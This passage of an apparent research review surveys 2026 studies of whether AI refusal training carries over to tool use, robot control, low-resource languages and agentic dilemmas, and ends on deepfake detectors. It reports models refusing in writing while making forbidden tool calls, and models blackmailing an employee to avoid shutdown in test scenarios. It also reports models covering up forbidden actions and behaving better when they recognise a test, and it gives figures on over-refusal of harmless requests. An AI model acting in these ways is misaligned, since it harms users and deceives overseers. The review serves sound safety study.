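The researchers used three wordings of the added instructions and averaged the results. Across eight open models, step 2 made little difference. From step 1 to step 4, refusal fell in every model. The smallest drop was 15.5 points (Gemma 4 12B, from 93.5% to 78.0%) and the largest was 84.4 points (Llama 3.1 8B, from 94.1% to 9.6%). Much of the fall came at step 3, before anyone had told the model to act. Llama's refusal rate at that step was 39.5%, or 55.1% when the researchers removed a system prompt line that conflicted with the instruction to reply in prose.

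This is good evidence that the presence of tools matters in itself. The comparison is imperfect, because a safety classifier judged the chat answers while a program searched the responses in the tool conditions for the harmful call. A model that was given tools but offered harmful advice in prose would pass the program's check, so the true fall at step 3 may be larger than the measured one.

A model can also have a low rate of unsafe calls because it is bad at using tools. To check for this, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, paired harmful and harmless requests that contained the same web address. The harmless request asked for a summary of the page, and the harmful one asked the model to use the page for something dangerous. Seven open models opened the page for 95–100% of the harmless requests and 7.8–89.9% of the harmful ones. Three closed models opened it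 for 93–99% of the harmless requests and 21–44% of the harmful ones. All ten could use the tool, so their lower rates on harmful requests reflected caution.

But a model could still give a harmful answer without opening the page. Mistral 7B had the lowest rate of harmful calls of the seven models, at 7.8%, but when it made no call, it often gave a harmful answer from memory. It did so for 59.5% of all harmful requests, which brought its total rate of harmful responses to 67.2%, the third highest. Conditioned divergence also misses these answers, because it counts only unsafe calls and not what the model writes.

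### Written refusals alongside forbidden calls

Sometimes a model refuses and complies in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested for this in six models that were recent in February 2026, using mock tools in six regulated fields and collecting 17,420 usable runs. The study scores the final written reply and the tool calls from the same run, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as a comparison between chat and tool use. A run is a "GAP" case if the reply refuses and reveals no private data but the model has already attempted a forbidden call.

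| | No forbidden call: neutral | No forbidden call: safety reminder | GAP: neutral | GAP: safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 4% |

Most of the forbidden calls came without a refusal. GLM attempted a forbidden call in 77% of its neutral runs and refused in writing in only 7%, so a low GAP rate isn't reassuring by itself. Still, anyone who monitors an agent by reading its replies would miss the GAP cases, and 219 of these remained across the six models with the safety reminder. Among runs with a written refusal, the share that also contained a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. Nawal and colleagues found something similar in their seven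 open models, where a written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the harmful calls.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field put some kind of pressure on the model, and the published figures pool them with the two plain ones. The tool call also comes before the final reply, so in some GAP cases the model may have looked up a record, found that it was private and declined to pass it on. That isn't quite the same as refusing a request while carrying it out, though in a real hospital the lookup alone could be a breach.

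In the tests with harmless requests, the rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs overall but 14.2% of DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek's poor results are probably somewhat exaggerated.

Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead is mainly "tool avoidance". Claude used no tools in 74% of its neutral runs, and in runs where a model did call a tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. Their conclusion seems too harsh, because a safe model should make no call when a request is forbidden, and leaving out the runs without calls removes those successes. To tell caution from reluctance, researchers need to check whether the model still uses its tools on harmless requests, as Nawal and colleagues did.

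### From chat to a robot arm

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested much newer models in a setting even further from chat. They gave seven models control of a two-armed robot: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The five tasks were to stab a baby doll, put a pressurised can on a burner, put a screwdriver in a toaster, put a power bank in water, and combine two cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed.

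When a user asked for step-by-step instructions in text, the models refused 73% of the time. When they controlled a simulated robot, they refused 18% to 25% of the time, depending on how they controlled its arms. Six of the models then controlled the real robot by sending positions for its grippers, and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request, never refused when controlling the real robot.

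The text requests name the objects, while the robot's instructions may just say "the can", so a model might comply because it doesn't know what the can contains. The researchers therefore gave some of the simulated robot agents the same list of objects that the text version had. With that list, models asked to describe their plan for the robot refused 172 times out of 210 for the can, the toaster and the power bank, while models controlling the simulated robot never refused.

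A model can know what an object is without working out the danger, and the transcripts suggest several different failures. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll. Fable read the labels on both cleaning products in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to mix them in 18 of those. In 174 runs where a model went ahead with the can, the model never mentioned pressure or explosion in its notes, although the same models bring up these hazards in text. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll correctly and stabbed it anyway. Only the last case looks like a plain failure to refuse. The others are failures to see or to think ahead, and more refusal training might not fix them.

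Robot control didn't always make the models more willing to comply, either. Both Claude models answered every text request about stabbing the doll, but that task drew more refusals than any other when models controlled the robot. The study used one wording per task and only five simulated trials for each model, task and method of control, so the figures for individual models are rough.

### Refusal rates by language

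Researchers call a language *high-resource* if there is a lot of text in it for training models and *low-resource* if there is little. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) sorts 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. It tests three open models on the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, machine-translated into each language. In the table, the first number is the share of harmful prompts that the model refused and the second is the share of harmless ones.

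| Share of Common Crawl | Languages | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 10, including English, Polish and Japanese | 85.6% / 0.9% | 94.5% / 1.7% | 83.5% / 0.6% | 87.9% / 1.1% |
| 0.1–1% | 7, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean | 74.4% / 2.5% | 92.5% / 1.6% | 69.8% / 1.1% | 78.9% / 1.7% |
| Below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba | 28.8% / 13.5% | 70.3% / 10.1% | 32.5% / 5.9% | 43.9% / 9.8% |

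The harmless prompts serve as a control, because a model that refuses at random, or that can't follow the language and apologises, will refuse some harmful prompts by accident. Qwen barely distinguished the two kinds of prompt in Yoruba, where it refused 43.5% of the harmful ones and 39.8% of the harmless ones. In Burmese it refused fewer harmful prompts (29.5%), which would make Yoruba look safer on that measure alone, but it refused only 8.4% of the harmless ones. On average, the difference between the two refusal rates fell from about 87 percentage points in the high-resource languages to 34 in the low-resource ones, a larger drop than in the refusal rate for harmful prompts alone.

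The amount of web text in a language is only a rough guide to how often models refuse in it. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in Swahili, a low-resource language, while Llama refused only 57.0% in Japanese, a high-resource one. The true refusal rates in low-resource languages may also be somewhat lower than the measured ones. People checked 600 of the automatic judgements in these languages and disagreed with 45. In 32 of those, the automatic judge had counted a response as a refusal when it wasn't one.

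Refusal can hold up better in larger models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B refused 91.5% of harmful prompts in Telugu and 93.0% in Kannada. But it also reports that telling four models they were being tested raised their refusal of harmful prompts by an average of 13.8 points. If models can sometimes recognise a test without being told, benchmark figures may overstate how often they refuse in real use.

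Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35–55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The English requests also had a different style from the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. The test used only 14 requests per language and included no harmless ones. A program scored the answers by looking for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could have counted a refusal written in Hausa as compliance. The true gap could be larger or much smaller than reported.

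A model can fail to help with a request without refusing it. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) distinguishes these two outcomes for agents that received requests in seven languages. When the four closed models made no tool call on a request in Lao or Haitian Creole, every response the researchers audited was a refusal. Among models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, only 65.5% of such responses in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole were refusals. A small model can look cautious in a language because it doesn't understand the request.

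### Do models recognise harm in low-resource languages?

Researchers disagree about why refusal falls. A model might not detect that a request in Amharic is harmful, or it might detect the harm and still not refuse. Both failures would produce the same answer, so researchers have looked inside the models.

Aziz and colleagues argue that the model detects harmful prompts even when it doesn't refuse them. They averaged the model's activations over harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless prompts. The difference is a direction in activation space, and they scored each new prompt by how far along it the prompt lies. In most of the 23 languages, the score separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.85, even where the model rarely refused. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages did score lower overall, perhaps too low to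 trigger a refusal.

They then tried to repair the problem without retraining. They used a small classifier, adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language, to flag harmful prompts, and strengthened the harm signal for those. Refusal of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. This partly supports their view, but about 68% of the harmful prompts that Qwen still did not refuse had been flagged and given the stronger signal, so something else must have been wrong in that model.

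Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar pattern with tools. A harm direction learned from chat still worked on tool-enabled prompts, with AUCs from 0.758 to 0.913, but the models refused only when the signal was stronger.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with native speakers correcting the translations. For each language they calculated the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and measured how much of the English difference it reproduced:

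retained share = 100% × (e · t) / (e · e)

Here e is the difference in English, t is the difference in the other language, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The retained share is 100% if the two differences are identical and 0% if they have nothing in common. It was below 10%, and sometimes negative, for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%.

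The two findings conflict less than they seem to. AUC depends only on whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, while the retained share depends on how much higher. Suppose harmful prompts score on average 10 points above harmless ones in English and 1 point above them in Hausa. The retained share is then 10%, but if individual Hausa prompts vary by only about 0.2 points, the score still separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Oppong and colleagues suggest that models may represent the relevant concepts in these languages without connecting them to refusal, which is close to what Aziz and colleagues say.

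The negative values are harder to reconcile. For Amharic in Llama the retained share was −7.4%, so harmful prompts scored slightly lower than harmless ones on the English measure, whereas Aziz and colleagues found scores well above chance in every low-resource language. The two teams used different prompts and model layers, and one derived its direction from English while the other used ten languages. Oppong and colleagues also warn that their evidence is correlational. Models split Amharic words into many small fragments before processing them, which could distort the measurements.

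Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, point to a weakness in the optimistic evidence. The harmless prompts that Aziz and colleagues used are ordinary instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones, so a probe might separate them by style alone. Balani and Panda trained a probe on English and tested it in nine other languages, first with unrelated harmless prompts and then with prompts from XSTest, a set in which the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

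| AUC | Unrelated harmless prompts | Similar-looking harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed much the same pattern. Poor translation doesn't fully explain it, since AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu but only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese, even though the three translations had similar measured quality. Splitting words into many fragments may account for part of the pattern, but nine languages are too few to tell how much.

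This result seriously challenges the claim that recognition survives intact. However, the experiment changed the harmful prompts along with the harmless ones, so the similar-looking harmless prompts may not be the only reason for the fall. The paper also calls its harmful prompts "safe requests" at one point, which is probably a slip but makes the set-up harder to check.

Balani and Panda suggest strengthening the English harm signal in these languages to see whether that restores the separation. Adding the same amount to every prompt's score can't do this directly, because it leaves their order unchanged. A more informative experiment would repeat the repair that Aziz and colleagues tried, using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that look alike, preferably written by native speakers. If the model then refused the harmful prompt in each pair and answered the harmless one, it must already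 have had the knowledge. If it refused both or neither, even with a strong boost, the problem would more likely be that it doesn't recognize harm. Both teams would need to use the same models, languages and layers, and the answer could well differ between Swahili and Amharic.

### Why a gap in behaviour doesn't reveal its cause

Gaps in what refusal training covered might explain all of these results, but that remains a hypothesis because none of the comparisons changed what a model had trained on. For tool use, Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that developers train models mainly on which *text* to produce, and that this training doesn't fully carry over to tool calls.

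The researchers also didn't know what the refusal training contained. Aziz and colleagues used web text as a proxy for coverage because developers usually don't publish the mixture of data behind a model. But a language's share of the web can't establish how many refusals in that language a developer included. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and lists several proposed causes, including uneven pretraining data and a shortage of human preference data from native speakers. A language short of one kind of data is usually short of the other, so comparing languages can't easily separate their effects.

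Tool training could also make models more compliant, even if their refusal training included plenty of harmful tool calls, because it teaches them to use tools when asked. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gap comes from pretraining, instruction training, safety training, tool training or some combination.

A model that refuses equally well in two settings wasn't necessarily trained on refusals in both. Gemma 3 may refuse reliably in Telugu because Google trained it on refusals in Telugu, or because what it learned in English transferred. To find out, someone would have to train two copies of a model, identical except that only one sees refusal examples from the setting in question, and test both in that setting. Nawal and colleagues did a limited version of this with tools, and found that training on text-only refusals reduced harmful tool calls in some models but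 did not eliminate them.

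## Training experiments that change what the data covers

To test whether a gap in the training data causes a failure, researchers can change the data, retrain the model, and test it on something the new data still leaves out. Several teams did this in 2026. Some fairly narrow data improved behaviour in very different settings, while data much closer to the test sometimes did little.

### Claude 4 and its chat-only safety training

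In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions when researchers put them in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one scenario, a model that handles a company's email reads that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee. Anthropic calls this kind of behaviour *agentic misalignment*.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for why Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved this way. Safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident. Training for other skills might have had a bad side effect. Or safety training might have left out situations like these, so the models fell back on what they had absorbed in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. They think the third explanation is largely right. The vast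 majority of the data that taught Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use, while the dilemmas require the model to use tools.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the model was falling back on pretraining. Its safety training seems to have become tied partly to the character called Claude. The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, improved the model's behaviour. But the run they describe used only exercises meant to make the model harmless, so other training, such as in coding, could still have made its behaviour worse.

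### Copies of the test

To cover the missing situations, the researchers had Claude generate scenarios built like the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation, totalling about 30 million tokens (words and word fragments). The test measured the average rate of harmful behaviour across three kinds of dilemma, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

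| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same advice without its final rewrite | 19% |

Training on transcripts of good behaviour in nearly identical situations cut the rate only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated a second set with added instructions, such as to be transparent and to leave final decisions to humans, and deleted those instructions before training. The AI made the right choice in both sets, but in the second it more often explained its choice in ethical terms. Training on the second set cut the rate to about 3%.

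Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but the result could also be explained by how much the training data differed from what the model already did. The first transcripts seem to have been the model's ordinary responses with the bad ones filtered out. Since Sonnet 4 already behaved well about 78% of the time, they may have contained little that was new to it. Answers written under extra instructions differed more from its usual responses, so it may have learned more from them whether or not the reasons mattered.

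Training on close copies of the test also did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of problems. Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. That result was accurate, but it predicted the model's behaviour elsewhere poorly. In situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on close copies.

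### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The researchers then tried a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, the person responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether to let automated defences do more without human approval. Claude discusses the blackout that led to the current rule and suggests ways to speed up approval, but leaves the decision to the people in charge.

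Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also had the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, so the improvement extended beyond the three dilemmas.

More chat data fixed Claude 4's misbehavior, which is hard to reconcile with the simple diagnosis that it misbehaved only because its safety data was all chat. The data also seems to have lacked careful reasoning about rules and human oversight, and this may have mattered more than the lack of tool use.

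The new advice data changed the format and put the user in the difficult position, but its subject was still close to the test's. The process for generating it started from a description of the behaviour the researchers wanted to prevent, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests.

The quality of the answers made a large difference. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Both versions of the dataset were chats about the same sort of dilemmas, so a reader could not have told from a list of their topics and formats which one worked.

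### Tools that the model never needed

Kutasov and colleagues tested the chat-only diagnosis more directly. They trained an early version of Sonnet 4 with reinforcement learning on harmful requests, mostly with no system prompt or a short one. For some runs, they added tool definitions and more complex system prompts to part of the exercises. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the model never needed the tools to respond.

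With these additions, the model improved faster on the dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* describes the reduction in misalignment as substantial in its introduction but as "small but significant" in its results section. The researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tools contributed. Still, making training examples merely look like an agent's working environment may help safety training carry over to that environment, and developers could easily make this change.

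### Eighty written refusals

Nawal and colleagues, who compared harmful and harmless web requests, also fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. The researchers then tested whether each model would open a web page to help with 296 other harmful requests.

| | Fall in harmful calls | Harmless requests with a tool call after training |
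|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 points | 95–99% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 54.8 points | 95–99% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 61.5 points | 95–99% |

Based on the rates in the main experiment, these models would still have made the call for about 51%, 30% and 28% of harmful requests. The training transferred, but not well enough for an operator to rely on it.

The last column is essential because training on text could teach a model to stop using tools. This happened to Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which stopped opening pages even for harmless requests. Qwen2.5 7B began repeating fragments of tool calls. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls also fell, to 80.7%. Nawal and colleagues treat all four runs as inconclusive because the damage to ordinary tool use hides any effect of the refusals.

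The three successes are evidence that refusal can carry over from text to tools without any examples of refused tool calls. All three involved one tool that only reads web pages. A model might be more or less careful with a tool that sends money, which the experiment didn't test.

### English refusals tested in 12 languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, changed the language instead of the format. They began with two Llama models whose tendency to refuse other developers had removed by finding and deleting the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. They then trained each model on 2,889 harmful requests in English, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, to prefer the refusal.

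They tested the results on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages, covering the same 14 kinds of harm. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

| | 8B: refusal removed | 8B: after English training | 70B: refusal removed | 70B: after English training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7% | 0.9% | 81.1% | Under 0.1% |
| German | 26.2% | 1.7% | 49.8% | 1.4% |
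| Polish | 79.0% | 2.0% | 88.9% | 2.1% |
| Slovak | 62.1% | 3.6% | 72.1% | 13.5% |
| Slovenian | 58.2% | 2.1% | 73.3% | 19.8% |
| Lithuanian | 41.9% | 3.4% | 50.4% | 8.2% |
| Latvian | 53.9% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 7.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training isn't enough to make a model safe in other languages. The 70B model's results in Slovak and Slovenian support this conclusion, as does its average of 0.5% after training on all 12 languages. But the 8B model's average was slightly worse after training on all 12 languages (3.5%) than after training on English alone, even though the 12-language training used 12 times as many examples.

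The 8B model's success may come partly from switching to English, where it had just learned to refuse. After English training, it answered in the user's language much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model kept answering in the user's language almost every time, so any refusal of a Slovenian request generally had to be in Slovenian. Refusing in English still prevents harm, but it would be a less impressive kind of transfer.

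Both models had also learned to refuse before anyone removed the tendency, so the English examples may have restored refusals that the original developers had trained in other languages instead of creating new ones. A model that had never learned to refuse might do worse. Some of the improvement could also be indiscriminate caution, because every training example favoured a refusal and the safety test contained no harmless requests that looked harmful.

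Adding languages to a model's safety training can also make it safer in languages the training data still lacks. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained open models on safety data from a collection covering 44 languages. The models' safety improved nearly as much in languages outside the training data as in those it included. On a test of harmful requests in up to 60 languages, the share of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 15.9% to 2.0%.

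The training also lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 84.0% to 68.5%. Another model, Olmo 3 7B, went from refusing 2.7% of harmless look-alike requests to refusing 19.8%. This increase in refusals probably overstates the problem somewhat, because people who checked a sample of the requests agreed that they were harmless only 65% of the time.

### Teaching the reasons before the behaviour

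Examples of good behaviour often don't make clear which principle they are meant to teach. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to make the principle clear before fine-tuning by training pretrained models on synthetic documents about a specification, a text that sets out how the model should behave and why.

In one experiment, researchers wrote two specifications that explained the same taste for certain cheeses, one by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one of the specifications, then fine-tuned both on identical chats expressing views such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. The copy trained on the affordability specification went on to favour affordable art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.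 Because the fine-tuning data was the same, its coverage could not explain the difference.

For a more serious test, the researchers wrote a specification about self-preservation and reasoning that the end justifies the means. They trained the models on the documents, then on chats of one question and one answer, and tested them on dilemmas in which an email agent might be replaced. Harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Training on chats that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

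Chat data improved behaviour in long tasks with tools, as Anthropic's advice dataset did. The documents mostly seem to have reduced the number of chats needed. Li and colleagues varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000, and at the high end Qwen3 came close to zero harmful behaviour even without the documents, provided the chats included reasoning.

They also compared specifications that shared five core rules. One added explanations of the values behind the rules, and another added more detailed rules at similar length. Both additions helped, but explanations were better at preventing a model from twisting its own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with more detailed rules.

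### Training that stayed narrow

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports less hopeful results. The company trained one copy of a model similar in size to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens. The documents described AIs choosing the right action in a dilemma and their reasons for rejecting the alternative. A second copy got documents in which the AI chooses badly, and a third got neither set. The company then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but gave them no safety training.

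On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On more realistic chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly did about equally well, and both matched or beat the third. On tests of the models as agents, the three were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misbehaviour of any kind may make the issue more prominent to a model, which could explain why even the bad examples sometimes helped.

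OpenAI's result seems to contradict Anthropic's work. Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents, and reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with material about Claude's constitution that emphasized stories of AIs behaving well. But OpenAI's blackmail test was one of the few where good examples beat bad ones, so the two companies' results partly agree on the test they share. The companies differ more in the training that followed. Anthropic checked that the benefit survived reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's model went through reinforcement learning on unrelated skills, which may have weakened the benefit.

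Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's December *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a statement of research plans, not an experimental result. But the team investigates why Claude misbehaves, and Lindsey lists recent incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

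Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that training aimed at particular benchmarks can also work beyond them. They had AI agents design training methods for ten problems such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Because these methods were the best of many attempts, the results are better evidence that targeted training can transfer than that it usually does.

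### What might explain the difference

Kutasov and colleagues favour the explanation that data transfers when it teaches reasons. Their comparisons support this, as does the finding that explaining values prevented models from twisting their rules. But the 80 written refusals and the English refusal data weren't designed to teach ethical reasoning, and both had large effects beyond what they covered. OpenAI's documents did explain the AI's choices, but their effect mostly didn't carry over to realistic tests. Reasons therefore seem neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. They may matter most when the right action takes judgement, as in a dilemma about being shut down. To decline an obviously harmful request in Slovenian, a model only needs to recognise something it already refuses in English.

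The evidence that more varied training data helps is mixed. The language study's best test compares training on English with training on six widely used languages, and measures results only on the other six languages. The 70B model gave harmful answers 9.1% of the time after English training and 5.2% after six-language training, while the 8B model's rate rose slightly, from 3.3% to 3.9%. The six-language set was six times larger, so even the 70B improvement could come from the amount of data rather than its variety. Adding unused tools and varied system prompts to Claude's training data helped only a little, while the small advice dataset had a very large effect despite containing only one kind of conversation.

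Refusals didn't transfer more reliably in larger models in these experiments. English refusals spread better in the 8B Llama than in the 70B one, but the 8B model was NeuralDaredevil, a community-made model, so the two differed in more than size. Written refusals reduced harmful tool calls nearly three times as much in Hermes 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with different fine-tuning, as in Llama 3.1 8B itself. A model's earlier training may matter more than its number of parameters.

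Krasnodębska and colleagues also suggest that refusals transfer better between related languages, but only some of their results fit this. They trained the 8B model on each language separately. After training in Portuguese, the model gave harmful answers to 2.1% of Spanish requests, its lowest rate in any language. After training in Italian, which is also closely related to Spanish, the rate for Spanish was 12.4%, compared with 3.4% after training in German. The rate for Slovenian was 17.1% after training in Slovak, a related language, but 1.4% after training in French, slightly lower than after training in Slovenian itself.

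The choice of training language had a clearer effect than how closely that language was related to the test language. Training in English or French worked well for almost every test language, but after training in Latvian, an average of about 21% of answers across the 12 languages were still harmful. The model probably understood English and French best to begin with, but the study didn't test that explanation.

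Another possibility is that safety training generalizes more easily to new formats and languages than to new kinds of wrongdoing. The advice data, the self-preservation specification and both sets of refusals covered much the same misconduct as the tests, though in different settings. By contrast, training on copies of three dilemmas didn't help in audits for other problems. Similarly, in the earlier experiment with withheld topics, a safety classifier worked on violence but not on copyright.

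Similar subject matter may make transfer more likely, but no team designed an experiment to test this idea, and some results count against it. The advice data also improved Claude's overall score on a broad audit, and the first set of test-like transcripts barely helped even though both subject and format matched. Poor answers in the training data can still cancel out the benefit of similar subject matter.

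### How far to trust the experiments

Unlike tests of finished products, these experiments can tie a difference in behaviour to the training data, if the copies of a model differ in nothing else. A model with extra safety training has also had more training overall, so a fair comparison gives the other copy an equal amount of neutral data. Nawal and colleagues compared their models before and after training, without a copy trained on neutral data, but their results on harmless requests show that three models hadn't simply stopped using tools.

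Chance is a bigger worry, since copies of a model trained on the same data can behave very differently, as McCoy and colleagues found with BERT. Nawal and colleagues trained each model once, with one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Krasnodębska and colleagues did one training run for each language, so a surprising result for a pair such as Italian and Spanish could be a fluke. Li and colleagues' main results are more reliable because they used four seeds, but they used only one when they varied the number of chats.

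Most of the models are also small or old. Nawal and colleagues used models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and Anthropic ran most of its experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues report that every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards improved when they applied their methods, but they also made other changes to those models and say they lack systematic evidence about scale.

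Outsiders can't see what a laboratory's safety training contained, so they can't check Anthropic's statement that Claude 4's was nearly all chat. Anthropic also built the audits and reported the improvement. It did publish the failure of its first remedy, and OpenAI published a largely negative result, which is reassuring. Li and colleagues used open models and released their code, so others can repeat their experiments without access to Claude.

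A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. OpenAI warns that documents about AI misbehaviour could teach a model to notice when it is being evaluated, which would improve its scores without making it safer in use. This risk is especially high for the fictional dilemmas, since training on thousands of similar stories makes them easier for a model to recognise.

The most useful next experiment for tools is a fairly simple one that Nawal and colleagues propose. It compares training on written refusals, on refused tool calls, and on both, with the same amount of training each time. If written refusals worked as well as refused tool calls across several seeds and kinds of tool, developers would have much less need to cover every tool in training.

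## Commercial products tested in conditions of use

Customers can test a commercial product on the material they need it for, and researchers have run such tests on deepfake detectors and medical imaging tools. For face recognition, the best-documented case is an FTC complaint that compares a company's advertising with its training data and test results.

### What deepfake detectors learn from

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to seem real. The label "deepfake detector" therefore implies that a product can detect swapped faces, cloned voices, altered backgrounds and completely invented scenes.

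FaceForensics++, a standard training set for video detectors, contains 1,000 genuine videos and 4,000 forgeries made from them by four methods, according to *Beyond Deepfake vs Real* (2025). Two of the methods replace one person's face with another's, and the other two change a person's expressions or movements. *FaceForensics++* (2019) reports that the faces had to be nearly front-facing, because the methods otherwise failed or left strong flaws. The set has no cloned voices and no scenes generated from scratch.

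The wider field has a similar focus. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, sorted 438 research papers by the threat they address. Of the 389 that address a specific threat, 71% concern face swaps or talking-head videos of public figures, as do 10 of the 13 widely cited benchmarks Raza examined. None of the 13 covers live calls or the fake intimate images people make of classmates and acquaintances. Raza sorted the papers by keyword rules, so the shares are approximate.

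Vendors publish little about their training data, so it is hard to know how far their products share these gaps. In March 2026 the New York Times found that several detectors struggled with complex images, such as one of an invented seaside port. The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, suggests some detectors may have been trained mostly on faces, for use in security and fraud prevention.

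### Deepfakes that circulated in 2024

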